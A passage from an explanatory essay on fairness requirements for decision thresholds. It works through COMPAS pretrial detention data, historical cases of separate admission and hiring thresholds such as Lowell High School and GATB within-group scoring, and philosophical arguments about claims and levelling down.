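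They also argued that a powerful enough model would work out people's groups from their other features. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found evidence of this in neural networks trained on photographs of celebrities. In 71 of 72 experiments, the more strongly they enforced statistical parity, the more accurately they could read the protected attribute, such as gender, from the network's internal state. Accuracy for gender reached 98 per cent in one case. Few candidates are masked in photographs, so such a network can come close to applying separate thresholds without being given anyone's gender.

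Yang and colleagues' 2026 theory shows that better software would not solve the problem, because even the best possible group-blind rule raises the threshold for masked members of the disadvantaged group. They extend the analysis to equal opportunity and false positive rate parity, and show that the requirement itself can make both groups lose. Lipton and colleagues' results could not establish this. In their income data, both groups' selection rates fell by about a percentage point but the gap did not narrow, so the approximation may have caused the fall.

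### The case for blindness

A group-blind rule gives the same answer to two people with identical features, whatever their group. Separate thresholds can give them different answers, which many people would regard as discrimination. Lipton and colleagues accept that in some settings it may be. But a group-blind rule can still treat two people who are equally likely to repay a loan differently, approving one and rejecting the other because of a feature as irrelevant as hair length.

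Keeping the order within a group matters only if the scores rank its members correctly. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, prove that separate thresholds on biased scores can reproduce the best fair decisions only if the bias has not changed the order within any group. For example, if past employers penalised career breaks, the scores may be too low for women who took breaks and about right for women who did not. A lower threshold for all women would not correct the order between them, but a rule that favours applicants with career breaks might. A group-blind rule could happen to favour these applicants, since career breaks are more typical of women, but it would also favour any other feature more typical of women, whether or not employers had penalised it.

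An institution may also have to use a group-blind rule because it does not know people's groups when it decides, as *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) warns that guessing each person's group and then applying the group-aware correction generally fails to achieve parity. Masked candidates, whose group is guessed wrongly, get the correction meant for the other group. The best group-blind rule instead takes account of how uncertain the guess is.

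Generali Lince and colleagues show that an institution with unreliable group labels can treat them as one more feature. A label that adds no information leaves the group-blind rule unchanged, and a perfect label turns it into the group-aware rule. In either case, the institution needs reliable group data for a sample of people to calculate how typical a feature is of each group.

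## When selection is a harm: the COMPAS detention data

In the examples so far, the people selected got something they wanted, such as a loan or a place at college. When a court decides whom to hold in jail before trial, selection harms the people selected. The score is the probability that a defendant will reoffend, and the court detains everyone whose score is above a threshold. A lower threshold is harsher because the court then detains people with a lower risk of reoffending.

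In detention, as in lending, PPV parity widens the gap in selection rates if the score distributions have similar shapes, and the group with the higher base rate is selected more often. In lending, that is the advantaged group, which gets more of the loans. In detention, the outcome is bad, so the disadvantaged group has the higher base rate and is detained more often. PPV parity therefore hurts the disadvantaged group in both settings, although it raises that group's threshold in lending and lowers it in detention.

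Other fairness measures also change meaning when selection means detention. Equal opportunity would require the court to detain the same share of future reoffenders in every group, although detention harms them. Defendants who would not reoffend have more to gain from false positive rate parity, under which the court wrongly detains the same share of them in every group. Some researchers mistake the harmful outcome for the beneficial one. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *It's COMPASlicated* that one of them had several times reviewed papers that treated a "high risk" label as the result a defendant would prefer, because the dataset coded it as positive.

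### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, labels scores of 5 or more out of 10 as medium or high risk. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* set out the evidence behind a news investigation of the score in Broward County, Florida. Courts there use the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later arrest records. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

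| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low score (FOR) | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its complaint on the first two rows. According to Baumann and colleagues, Northpointe replied that such error rates are the wrong test for a risk score, and that COMPAS was fair because it satisfied PPV and FOR parity. On ProPublica's counts, the PPVs are fairly close but the FORs differ by six percentage points, so COMPAS satisfies this parity only roughly. The two sides' measures conflict because the base rates in these counts differ, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

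The two sides' measures also move the thresholds in opposite directions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* used data from the same county to predict arrests for violent crime. A single threshold that detains 30 per cent of all defendants would detain 40 per cent of the Black defendants and 18 per cent of the white ones. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of the Black defendants and 14 per cent of the white ones. To equalise the overall detention rates (statistical parity) or the rates among those not arrested (false positive rate parity), a court has to give Black defendants a higher, more lenient threshold. If it still detained 30 per cent of all defendants, released defendants would commit an estimated 9 per cent more violent crime under statistical parity, and 7 per cent more under false positive rate parity, than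 under the single threshold. A court that enforced Northpointe's measures would generally have to be stricter with Black defendants instead.

### Three courts with different priorities

Baumann and colleagues tested this on ProPublica's data. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, instead of using the COMPAS scores. Its predictions were correct for 69 per cent of defendants. They compared Caucasian defendants, whose base rate was 0.40, with all others, whose base rate was 0.49. The second group is mostly Black but also includes Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants.

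The imagined court gains 1 from each correct decision, whether it detains a future reoffender or releases someone who will not reoffend. The value of a mistake varies. Here α is the court's gain from detaining a future reoffender rather than releasing them, and β is its gain from detaining rather than releasing someone who would not reoffend.

| | Equal costs | Wrongful detention weighted tenfold | Missed reoffender weighted tenfold |
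|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a wrongful detention | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Value of releasing a reoffender | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| α | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| β | −1 − 1 = −2 | −10 − 1 = −11 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Threshold, −β/(α − β) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 11/13 = 0.85 | 2/13 = 0.15 |

A court that mainly fears jailing harmless people therefore detains only defendants with a risk above 85 per cent, while one that mainly fears releasing reoffenders detains anyone with a risk above 15 per cent. The next table gives the results for each court, with Caucasian defendants first in each pair.

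| | Equal costs | Wrongful detention weighted tenfold | Missed reoffender weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement: threshold | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| No requirement: PPV | 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.42 and 0.50 |
| No requirement: FOR | 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 0.11 and 0.11 |
| PPV parity: thresholds | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.84 and 0.85 | 0.27 and 0.05 |
| PPV parity: common PPV | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
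| FOR parity: thresholds | 0.57 and 0.47 | 0.98 and 0.62 | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| FOR parity: common FOR | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Non-Caucasian defendants face the lower threshold under five of the six fair rules, and under the sixth the thresholds differ by only 0.01. The same model can pass or fail Northpointe's test depending on the court's priorities. Without any fairness requirement, the two groups' PPVs are almost the same at a threshold of 0.85 but differ by eight percentage points at 0.15. Baumann and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to call a prediction model fair because it meets PPV or FOR parity, since parity depends on the court's threshold.

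Each requirement has its largest effect when it applies to most of the group. A court with a threshold of 0.15 detains nearly everyone, so each group's PPV is close to its base rate, and the base rates differ. The few people it releases have similarly low scores in both groups. With a threshold of 0.85, the court releases nearly everyone, so each group's FOR is close to its base rate.

### Equal reoffending rates among detained defendants

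When the court that weights missed reoffenders tenfold has no fairness requirement, 42 per cent of the Caucasians it detains would reoffend, compared with 50 per cent of the non-Caucasians. By the outcome test, this court looks biased against Caucasians because it seems to detain them on weaker grounds, but it applies the same threshold to everyone.

To equalise the two groups' PPVs, the court raises the Caucasian threshold from 0.15 to 0.27 and lowers the non-Caucasian threshold to 0.05. Both PPVs are then 0.49, the non-Caucasian base rate, because the court jails almost everyone in that group. Similarly, the bank in population 2 lent to almost everyone in group 1.

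For this court, detaining a person with a risk of p is worth 13p − 2 more than releasing them. Under PPV parity, the court detains a non-Caucasian defendant with a risk of 0.10, at an expected loss of 0.7, and releases a Caucasian defendant with a risk of 0.25, at an expected loss of 1.25. The base-rate identity gives rough detention rates. Without the parity requirement, the court detains more than 90 per cent of both groups. With it, the court detains about 70 per cent of the Caucasians and practically all the non-Caucasians. Of the people it then releases, 18 per cent of the Caucasians reoffend, compared with 3 per cent of the very few non-Caucasians.

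### Equal reoffending rates among released defendants

FOR parity requires released defendants to reoffend at the same rate in every group. Baumann and colleagues solve this problem by treating release as the selection. Suppose the court weights wrongful detention tenfold and a share w of the people it releases will reoffend. Each release is then worth, on average,

−αw − β(1 − w) = 11 − 13w

more than a detention. At a given w below 0.85, the court wants to release as many people as it can. The argument behind Theorem 3 then applies in mirror image. If w is below a group's base rate, the largest set that the court can release consists of everyone below a threshold, which is the ordinary rule. If w is above the base rate, the largest set consists of everyone above a threshold, so the court would detain the group's safest members and release the most dangerous.

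With a threshold of 0.85 for everyone, 38 per cent of released Caucasians and 46 per cent of released non-Caucasians reoffend. The court can raise the Caucasian rate by releasing more high-risk Caucasians, but even releasing all of them only raises it to their base rate of 40 per cent. To equalise the rates, the court must also detain enough of the riskier non-Caucasians to lower the rate among those released from 46 to 40 per cent. This takes a threshold of 0.62 for non-Caucasians, while the Caucasian threshold rises to 0.98.

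The base-rate identity implies that the share of Caucasians in jail falls from about 4 per cent to almost none, while the share of non-Caucasians rises from about 7 to about 25 per cent. Although this court regards a wrongful detention as ten times as bad as a mistaken release, 24 per cent of the non-Caucasians it now detains would not have reoffended, up from 8 per cent. Among the very few Caucasians it detains, the figure is 1 per cent.

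Baumann and colleagues' commentary on this case conflicts with their table of results. They attribute the gap between the thresholds to a lower base rate among non-Caucasians, but that group's base rate is higher both in the table (0.49 against 0.40) and in an earlier passage of the text. They also write in a footnote that FOR parity gives the disadvantaged group a slightly higher threshold in this case, but in the table that group's threshold is much lower (0.62 against 0.98). The table is more reliable because its figures fit both the base-rate identity and the logic of FOR parity. The footnote may have been meant for PPV parity in the same case, where the thresholds are 0.84 for Caucasians and 0.85 for non-Caucasians.

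### A projected upper-bound rule

None of the six rules is an upper-bound rule. Baumann and colleagues state in another footnote that one would appear if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller and the court weighted missed reoffenders tenfold. The court would then release the non-Caucasians with the highest risk and detain the rest. They report no calculation, so this is a projection from population 3 rather than a result from the data.

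The projection is plausible. If the group were small enough, the court would lose less by releasing the group's riskiest members, which brings the group's PPV below 0.49, than by releasing so many Caucasians. But non-white defendants make up about two thirds of ProPublica's sample, so Broward County is far from that situation. The rule would also be harder to defend than its counterpart in lending, because a court most concerned about missing reoffenders would be releasing the people most likely to reoffend.

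### Rearrests, missing outcomes and assumed costs

The data record arrests, not crimes. Bao and colleagues point out that nobody can observe reoffending directly, and that errors in arrest data are related to race because policing differs from place to place. If heavier policing explains part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.49, PPV parity makes the court detain more low-risk non-Caucasians partly because police arrest that group more readily. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the accuracy supposedly lost to fairness is suspect for the same reason, since a rule that predicts arrests less well may predict crime no worse. That is possible, but they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so we cannot tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in reoffending. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity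 of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the same records only to illustrate a statistical test, and explicitly does not recommend rearrest as a target for prediction.

ProPublica's file also contains an error that affects base rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters dropped people they had followed for less than two years, but only if those people had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds, but it does change PPV and FOR, the rates that Baumann and colleagues equalise. The base rates in their experiment imply an overall rate of about 46 per cent, so their data very probably contain the error. The error does not affect the thresholds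 of 0.50, 0.85 and 0.15, which depend only on the costs, but correcting it would probably shift the fair thresholds.

Bao and colleagues describe two further gaps. Police can rearrest only people whom a court has released, so the data contain little information about defendants who stayed in jail. A two-year follow-up also includes arrests made after the case has closed, when pretrial detention could no longer have prevented them.

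The weights given to errors are also assumptions. Baumann and colleagues chose the tenfold weights to show how much the results depend on the weighting, and a court that detained over 90 per cent of defendants would be extraordinary. The researchers also give every wrongful detention the same weight, whether or not the person loses a job or a home, and count an arrest for a minor offence the same as one for a violent crime.

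The experiment covers one county and models a court that always follows its thresholds. In practice, judges usually make the final decision. According to Bao and colleagues, many judges ignore the recommendations of risk scores, and some studies suggest that judges depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

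## What happened when schools and employers used separate thresholds

Several institutions have openly set different thresholds for different groups. Most did so to control the mix of people they admitted or hired, and they usually set the higher threshold for the group with better marks. This fits the theory, since statistical parity never raises the threshold for the group that an institution selects less often. But in two of the best-documented cases, girls and Chinese Americans, both historically disadvantaged groups, needed higher marks.

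### Higher marks for girls

Lowell High School is a selective public school in San Francisco. In the early 1970s it took roughly the top 15 per cent of the city's junior high school leavers, ranked by their average grades in four academic subjects. From 1970 the school district required higher grades from girls than from boys. In 1970 and 1971, boys needed an average of 3.0 out of 4 and girls 3.25. In 1972 the thresholds rose to 3.25 for boys and 3.50 for girls.

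The district wanted equal numbers of boys and girls. Between 1962 and 1969, when both sexes faced the same standard, girls had outnumbered boys in 11 of 15 half-yearly intakes. The district promised to reverse the thresholds if qualified boys outnumbered qualified girls, but that never happened.

In *Berkelman v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1974), a federal appeals court struck down the rule under the Equal Protection Clause because the district had not proved that a balance of the sexes improves education. The court also found inconclusive evidence for another possible justification, that girls get better grades when young but boys catch up in high school. It allowed the school to keep selecting by grades, although this admitted relatively few Black and Spanish-American students. A separate programme admitted some of these students with grades half a point below the usual requirement,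 and the plaintiffs complained only that it was too small.

Boston's two Latin schools, one for boys and one for girls, also held girls to a higher standard, but because of space rather than for balance. The boys' building had about 3,000 seats and the girls' about 1,500. Officials filled each school's places from the top entrance examination mark down. In 1970 the threshold was 120 out of 200 for boys and 133 for girls. A single threshold for all 648 places would have been 127.

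In *Bray v. Lee* (1972), a federal judge ordered the city to use the same standard for both sexes. Up to 177 girls had been rejected with marks that would have admitted a boy. Of the 95 who still wanted a place, the judge admitted the 47 who scored at least 127. He turned down the others, including three of the four girls named in the lawsuit, because they would have been rejected under a common threshold too.

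Northern Ireland imposed almost exact statistical parity between the sexes in grammar school admissions. Children sat tests at about age 11 for places at these academically selective schools. Gallagher writes in *Education and Religion in Northern Ireland* that officials ranked boys and girls on separate lists. From 1987, the top 27 per cent on each list qualified for a free place. Earlier in the decade, the top 20 per cent of each sex had qualified automatically, and the next 10 per cent could have a place if a school would take them.

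When officials set the earlier grade boundaries, they counted children who skipped the tests as having got the lowest grade. Parity therefore applied to all boys and girls of that age, including those who skipped the tests. More boys than girls skipped them, so a boy who sat the tests had a slightly better chance than a girl who sat them.

According to Gallagher, the separate lists ended in 1988 after a court case that the Equal Opportunities Commission supported. In the British Parliament that July, an MP cited a High Court finding of sex discrimination and asked what the government would do for the girls who had lost out (Hansard, 1988). The minister declined to comment because the case was still before the courts.

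### Chinese American applicants at Lowell

Chinese students were already overrepresented at Lowell in the early 1970s, when they held 30 per cent of its places but made up 18 per cent of the district's high school students. In 1983 a court approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, to end a lawsuit over segregation in the city's schools. The decree divided students into nine racial and ethnic groups and capped each group at 45 per cent of the students at an ordinary school, or 40 per cent at an "alternative" school such as Lowell.

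By 1993, so many Chinese American students had high marks that the cap led to very different thresholds. *Admissions Policy for S.F.'s Top Public Schools Debated* (Bradley, 1993) gives the figures for that year, when Lowell awarded up to 69 points for grades and test results.

| Group | Applicants | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 682 | 66 |
| White | 355 | 59 |
| Hispanic | 157 | 56 |
| Black | 77 | 56 |
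| All applicants, including other groups | 1,656 | |

(Japanese and Filipino applicants also needed 59.)

Chinese Americans made up 41 per cent of the applicants, so a 40 per cent cap came close to statistical parity between them and everyone else, provided that all groups accepted places equally often. This was a coincidence, because the decree limited a group's share of the places regardless of how many of its members applied. If Chinese Americans had made up 60 per cent of applicants, the same cap would have cut their chance of admission to less than half that of other applicants. Under a cap on places, the group with the best marks can have the lowest selection rate, which statistical parity would not allow.

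After parents protested, the superintendent raised the cap at Lowell to 45 per cent. The school eventually admitted about 160 more Chinese Americans, including everyone with at least 61 points, which was still two points above the threshold for white applicants.

Chinese Americans disagreed about the remedy. The Chinese American Democratic Club objected to the caps themselves. Henry Der, who led Chinese for Affirmative Action, accepted the caps but wanted one threshold for Chinese, white, Japanese and Filipino applicants, followed by a lottery that kept each group within its limit. Under this plan, a Chinese American with 60 points would have had a chance of a place. The plan would have removed the difference in thresholds but sacrificed within-group fairness, because a Chinese American with 69 points could have lost to one with 60.

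The thresholds also depended on how families described themselves. Der noted that many students the district counted as "other nonwhites" were ethnic Chinese from Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The district's enrolment form listed thirteen racial and ethnic categories and let parents tick only one, according to the appeals court in *Ho by Ho v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1998).

Three Chinese American children had brought that case in 1994. According to the lawsuit, one of them, Patrick Wong, had missed Lowell's threshold for Chinese Americans but met the one for other groups (Education Week, *Judge Blocks Bid To Ax Quotas in S.F. Schools*, 1997). Lowell changed its policy while the case was under way. From autumn 1996 it admitted every applicant with more than 63 points, whatever their ethnicity (Education Week, *Equity & Diversity*, 1996). It chose a fifth of its students partly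 on community service and leadership, but kept the 40 per cent cap.

The appeals court ruled in 1998 that the district could assign students by race only if it proved this was still necessary to correct the effects of past official discrimination. The parties settled on the day the trial was due to begin. The trial judge thought the district would almost certainly have lost, and in *San Francisco NAACP v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1999) he approved the settlement, which barred the district from admitting students to a school because of their race or ethnicity, with narrow exceptions.

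Objectors to the settlement cited newspaper reports that fewer Black and Latino students were due to enter Lowell that autumn than before. The judge replied that the district had had too little time to design a better race-neutral system. The district later tried a "diversity index" that did not consider race. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, some schools had become segregated again by 2005, and another judge refused to extend the decree after concluding that the index had not produced integration.

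### Thresholds based on prediction

Different thresholds can also be justified if the same test mark predicts different results in different groups. US psychologists studied this problem intensively after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how the psychologists' definitions of fairness anticipated those now used for machine learning. Three proposals from the period give very different thresholds.

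- **Cleary.** In *Test Bias* (1968), Anne Cleary called a test biased against or in favour of a group if it consistently predicts too low or too high a performance for the group's members. The remedy is to predict each group's performance separately and require the same predicted performance from everyone. If a test overpredicts a minority's performance, the minority then needs a higher mark.
- **Einhorn and Bass.** In *Methodological Considerations Relevant to Discrimination in Employment Testing* (1971), Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed that an employer should decide how great a risk of failure it will accept. It should then set each group's threshold at the mark that carries that risk.
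- **Thorndike.** In *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* (1971), Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected from a group should be in proportion to the number who would succeed. If an employer hires as many people from the majority as would succeed there, it should do the same for the minority.

Cleary studied three racially integrated colleges and found overprediction at one of them, where admission tests predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. She found no significant difference between the groups at the other two.

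To compare the rules, suppose that an employer tests a majority and a minority group. Test marks follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 50 in the majority, 40 in the minority and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Job performance has the same spread, and anyone who reaches 50 succeeds. Expected performance is

25 + 0.5 × mark in the majority, and 23 + 0.5 × mark in the minority.

The majority's formula therefore overpredicts the minority's performance by 2 points. Fifty per cent of the majority would succeed, compared with 24 per cent of the minority. The employer wants everyone it hires to have at least an even chance of succeeding, so it requires a mark of 50 from the majority. The table shows each rule's effect on the minority, with the majority's figures in the first row.

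| Rule | Threshold mark | Score p at that mark | Share hired | Success rate of those hired | Share hired of those who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Minority: same mark | 50 | 0.41 | 16% | 53% | 35% |
| Minority: Cleary, or Einhorn and Bass | 54 | 0.50 | 8% | 60% | 20% |
| Minority: Thorndike | 47 | 0.34 | 24% | 47% | 47% |
| Minority: statistical parity | 40 | 0.21 | 50% | 37% | 76% |

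The rules of Cleary and of Einhorn and Bass halve the minority's hiring rate compared with using the same mark for both groups. Yet both groups face the same threshold in terms of p, because a mark of 54 in the minority corresponds to the same p as a mark of 50 in the majority. This threshold is the best one for an employer with no fairness requirement. It does not produce PPV parity, because of infra-marginality. To equalise the success rates among those hired without changing the majority's threshold, the employer would have to raise the minority's above 54.

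The two rules coincide here because the employer accepts an even chance of success and performance varies equally around the prediction in both groups. If the employer wanted a 75 per cent chance, the thresholds would be about 62 for the majority and 66 for the minority. Suppose the minority's performance were also harder to predict, with a standard deviation around the prediction of 10 points instead of 8.7. Cleary's rule would leave the minority's threshold at 66, since expected performance has not changed. Einhorn and Bass's rule would raise it to 67.5, because a minority candidate who scored 66 would now have less than a 75 per cent chance of success.

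In the example, the minority averages one standard deviation below the majority on the test but only 0.7 below in performance. With the same cutoff for both groups, the employer hires 16 per cent of the minority, although 24 per cent would succeed. Thorndike was concerned with this gap, and his rule closes it by accepting minority candidates with a 34 per cent chance of success.

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick raised a problem with Thorndike's rule in *An Evaluation of Some Models for Culture-Fair Selection* (1976). If selections should be in proportion to successes, rejections should presumably be in proportion to failures, but the two demands can conflict. Suppose the employer has jobs for only 25 per cent of the majority, half as many as would succeed. The rule then gives jobs to 12 per cent of the minority. But the employer rejects 75 per cent of the majority, one and a half times the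 share who would fail. Applying the same ratio to the minority, 76 per cent of whom would fail, would mean rejecting 114 per cent of the group.

### Telling a quota from a correction

An institution that raises one group's threshold to meet a quota requires a higher p from that group, while one that corrects for overprediction requires a higher mark from the group but the same p as from everyone else. The two kinds of threshold can look identical from outside, and the San Francisco school district gave both reasons for its higher standard for girls.

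If boys at Lowell really did catch up, a girl with a grade average of 3.25 might have been no more likely to do well than a boy with 3.0, and the higher threshold for girls would have corrected a misleading measure. But the district promised to reverse the thresholds if boys came to outnumber girls, which suggests that it was trying to balance the numbers of boys and girls. A change in the number of qualified boys would not mean that their grades had started to overpredict their performance.

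Northern Ireland's rule would be no better as a correction. If boys there later caught up with girls, a correction would base the gap between the thresholds on how far they caught up. Taking the top 27 per cent of each sex bases the gap on what makes the shares equal. The two gaps would match only if boys and girls ended up performing equally well. To justify a correction, an institution needs to follow students and compare the later results of boys and girls who had the same marks. The Lowell district had no conclusive evidence of this kind. The cap on Chinese American students was meant to achieve desegregation and did not rest on prediction.

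### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The largest American experiment with separate thresholds was in employment. State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests developed for the US Employment Service, to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers. According to *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, the service gave the states a new method called within-group scoring in 1981. Each applicant received a percentile that compared them with members of their own group.

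*Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), a National Research Council report, describes how employment offices converted each applicant's raw mark to a percentile within a comparison group. The groups were samples of Black, Hispanic and other employees who had taken the test in earlier studies. Offices referred applicants in order of percentile, and employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' groups. For one family of jobs, a percentile of 70 meant a raw mark of 283 for a Black applicant and 327 for a white one, so a white applicant with 320 would have ranked below a Black applicant with 283.

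The method comes close to statistical parity if applicants in each group compare similarly with the employees in that group's sample. It also keeps the order of applicants within each group. But the method was not explained openly to applicants. Reason describes a white applicant in Virginia in 1989 whose handout said that a result of 50 meant outperforming 49 per cent of people nationwide, without mentioning that the comparison was within racial groups. Congress banned group-adjusted test scores in 1991.

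The National Research Council acknowledged that within-group scoring was race-conscious. It argued that marks should be adjusted because imperfect prediction harms qualified minority applicants more than qualified majority applicants. This can happen even when a test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, as a small change to the earlier example shows. Suppose the formula 25 + 0.5 × mark now holds for both groups, so there is no overprediction and 31 per cent of the minority would succeed. The employer requires a mark of 50 from everyone.

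| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share hired of those who would succeed | 67% | 32% |
| Share hired of those who would fail | 33% | 9% |

The employer wrongly rejects a third of the capable majority applicants but two thirds of the capable minority applicants, and the applicants it wrongly hires are mostly from the majority. This happens because the groups differ by a full standard deviation on the test but by only half of one in performance. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the two gaps would be equal, and the employer would hire every capable applicant in both groups.

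This argument supports some adjustment, but not necessarily as much as within-group scoring makes. In the example, hiring the top half of each group lowers the minority's threshold to 40. The employer then hires 74 per cent of the minority applicants who would succeed, compared with 67 per cent in the majority. Equal opportunity, which gives applicants who would succeed the same chance in both groups, requires a minority threshold of about 42. The weaker the test, the closer together the two minority thresholds are, because a test that predicts little selects people who would succeed at almost the same rate as everyone else in their group.

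Adjustment also hurts the employer because a smaller share of its minority hires succeed. With a threshold of 40, the share is 45 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at the common threshold and 67 per cent among majority hires.

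## Whether such rules can be morally justified

The schools and employers that used separate thresholds chose them for a purpose, but nobody wanted the result in the two main loan examples. The bank was looking for the cheapest way to meet a requirement to equalise repayment rates. In population 2, it required a score of 0.44 from the group with the lower base rate and 0.08 from the other. In population 3, it refused everyone in the small group who scored above 0.81. Whether either rule is defensible depends on what applicants can fairly expect from a bank and what equal repayment rates are supposed to achieve.

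### Who has the stronger claim to a loan

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to them, whether or not giving it to them would do the most good.

Baumann and colleagues similarly argue in their 2023 summary that people who will have the outcome of interest often have a stronger moral claim to selection than people who will not. If this is true of lending, the upper-bound rule in population 3 satisfies weaker claims ahead of stronger ones. Because of the requirement, the bank refuses 32 strong applicants, about 28 of whom would have repaid, and lends to 17 weak applicants, about 4 of whom will repay.

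The argument also counts against the higher threshold for group 0 in population 2, where the bank refuses an applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.43 and lends to one from group 1 with a score of 0.10. This rule satisfies within-group fairness, but if being likely to repay gives people a claim, it should give members of both groups the same claim. A bank might have a reason to treat the groups differently. For example, the scores might understate how reliably one group repays, or the bank might want to help repair a past injustice. But such reasons would usually support a lower threshold for group 0.

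However, being likely to repay a loan may not give anyone a claim to one. Repayment mainly matters to the bank, which can want good customers without owing them anything. The argument is stronger when the score measures something that directly affects what others owe a person. Sick people have claims to treatment because they need it, and defendants who would not reoffend have a strong claim to stay out of jail. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a court that releases riskier defendants ahead of safer ones.

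An upper-bound rule is hard to defend even if the chance of repayment does not affect anyone's claim to a loan. All members of the small group would then have equal claims. When people have equal claims to something they cannot share, Broome recommends a lottery, which gives everyone the same chance. The upper-bound rule instead guarantees loans to weak applicants and gives strong ones no chance. It would match people's claims only if those claims grew stronger as the chance of repayment fell. That could be true if the poorest applicants need money most, but a loan the borrower probably cannot repay is a poor way to meet that need.

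Broome also argues that stronger claims should not simply override weaker ones, so fairness can require a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances. Suppose the bank gave each applicant in population 3 a chance of a loan equal to their score. Then 50 per cent of the large group's borrowers and 67 per cent of the small group's would repay, so this lottery would not produce PPV parity. No lottery that favours stronger applicants could bring the small group's rate down to the bank's target of 0.55. If q is an applicant's chance of a loan, a group's PPV is

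E[qp]/E[q] = E[p] + Cov(q, p)/E[q],

where E is the average over the group, so that E[p] is the base rate. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if q tends to fall as p rises. To bring the small group's PPV below its base rate of 0.60, the bank has to give weaker applicants better chances overall, whatever method it uses.

The lotteries that sufficiency requires are less objectionable. In the example with three scores, strong and middling applicants had a 90 per cent chance of a loan, and weak applicants had a 15 per cent chance. A strong applicant could lose to a weak one, but only by bad luck in a draw that favoured the strong applicant.

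Arguments from claims depend on comparing people, since a refused applicant complains that someone with a weaker claim got the loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers complaints that involve no comparison. A borrower with a score of 0.10 who defaulted and lost their credit rating could complain that the loan harmed them, even if the bank had lent to everyone else too.

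### Levelling down

Derek Parfit raised the levelling-down objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If it were, a disaster that made better-off people as badly off as everyone else would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would benefit nobody.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness metrics encourage levelling down because they measure only the differences in outcomes between groups. A developer can satisfy such a metric without helping anyone, either by harming all the groups or by worsening results for the more successful ones until they match the least successful. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and point out that it conflicts with the field's aim of improving outcomes for historically disadvantaged groups. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but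 find that developers do not currently do the measurement or reporting that would justify it.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (by Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors) contains a medical example that comes close to pure levelling down. Suppose doctors should screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5 per cent. That group includes 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans. To screen 75 per cent of each group, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 per cent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would have a test not worth having. There are enough tests for everyone, so nobody would gain from either change.

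Population 3 is less clear because the bank lends to 17 weak applicants in the small group whom it would otherwise have refused. Whether they benefit depends on how much harm a default does to a borrower, relative to the good a repaid loan does. Their average chance of repaying is 22 per cent, so the loans help them on balance only if this ratio is below about 0.3. The bank also turns away about 200 people in the large group, whose average chance of repaying is 33 per cent. Refusal harms them on balance if the ratio is below about 0.5 and benefits them if it is higher.

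| Harm of a default relative to the benefit of a repaid loan | Who gains, on average, from PPV parity |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | The 17 weak applicants in the small group |
| About 0.3 to 0.5 | Nobody |
| Above about 0.5 | The people in the large group who avoid a bad loan |

The 32 strong applicants lose in all three cases. Population 3 is therefore a case of pure levelling down, in Parfit's sense, only in the middle range. It fits Mittelstadt and colleagues' description more easily because their description concerns groups rather than individuals. The small group as a whole is worse off at any ratio, with about 92 repaid loans instead of 116 and 76 defaults instead of 67. If the ratio is below 0.5, the large group is worse off too.

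In population 2, the bank gives 24 fewer loans per 100 people in the worse-off group (group 0) and 8 more per 100 in the better-off group (group 1), so this is not a case of levelling down. The gap in lending more than doubles, which gives people who care about equal access to loans as much reason to object as anyone else.

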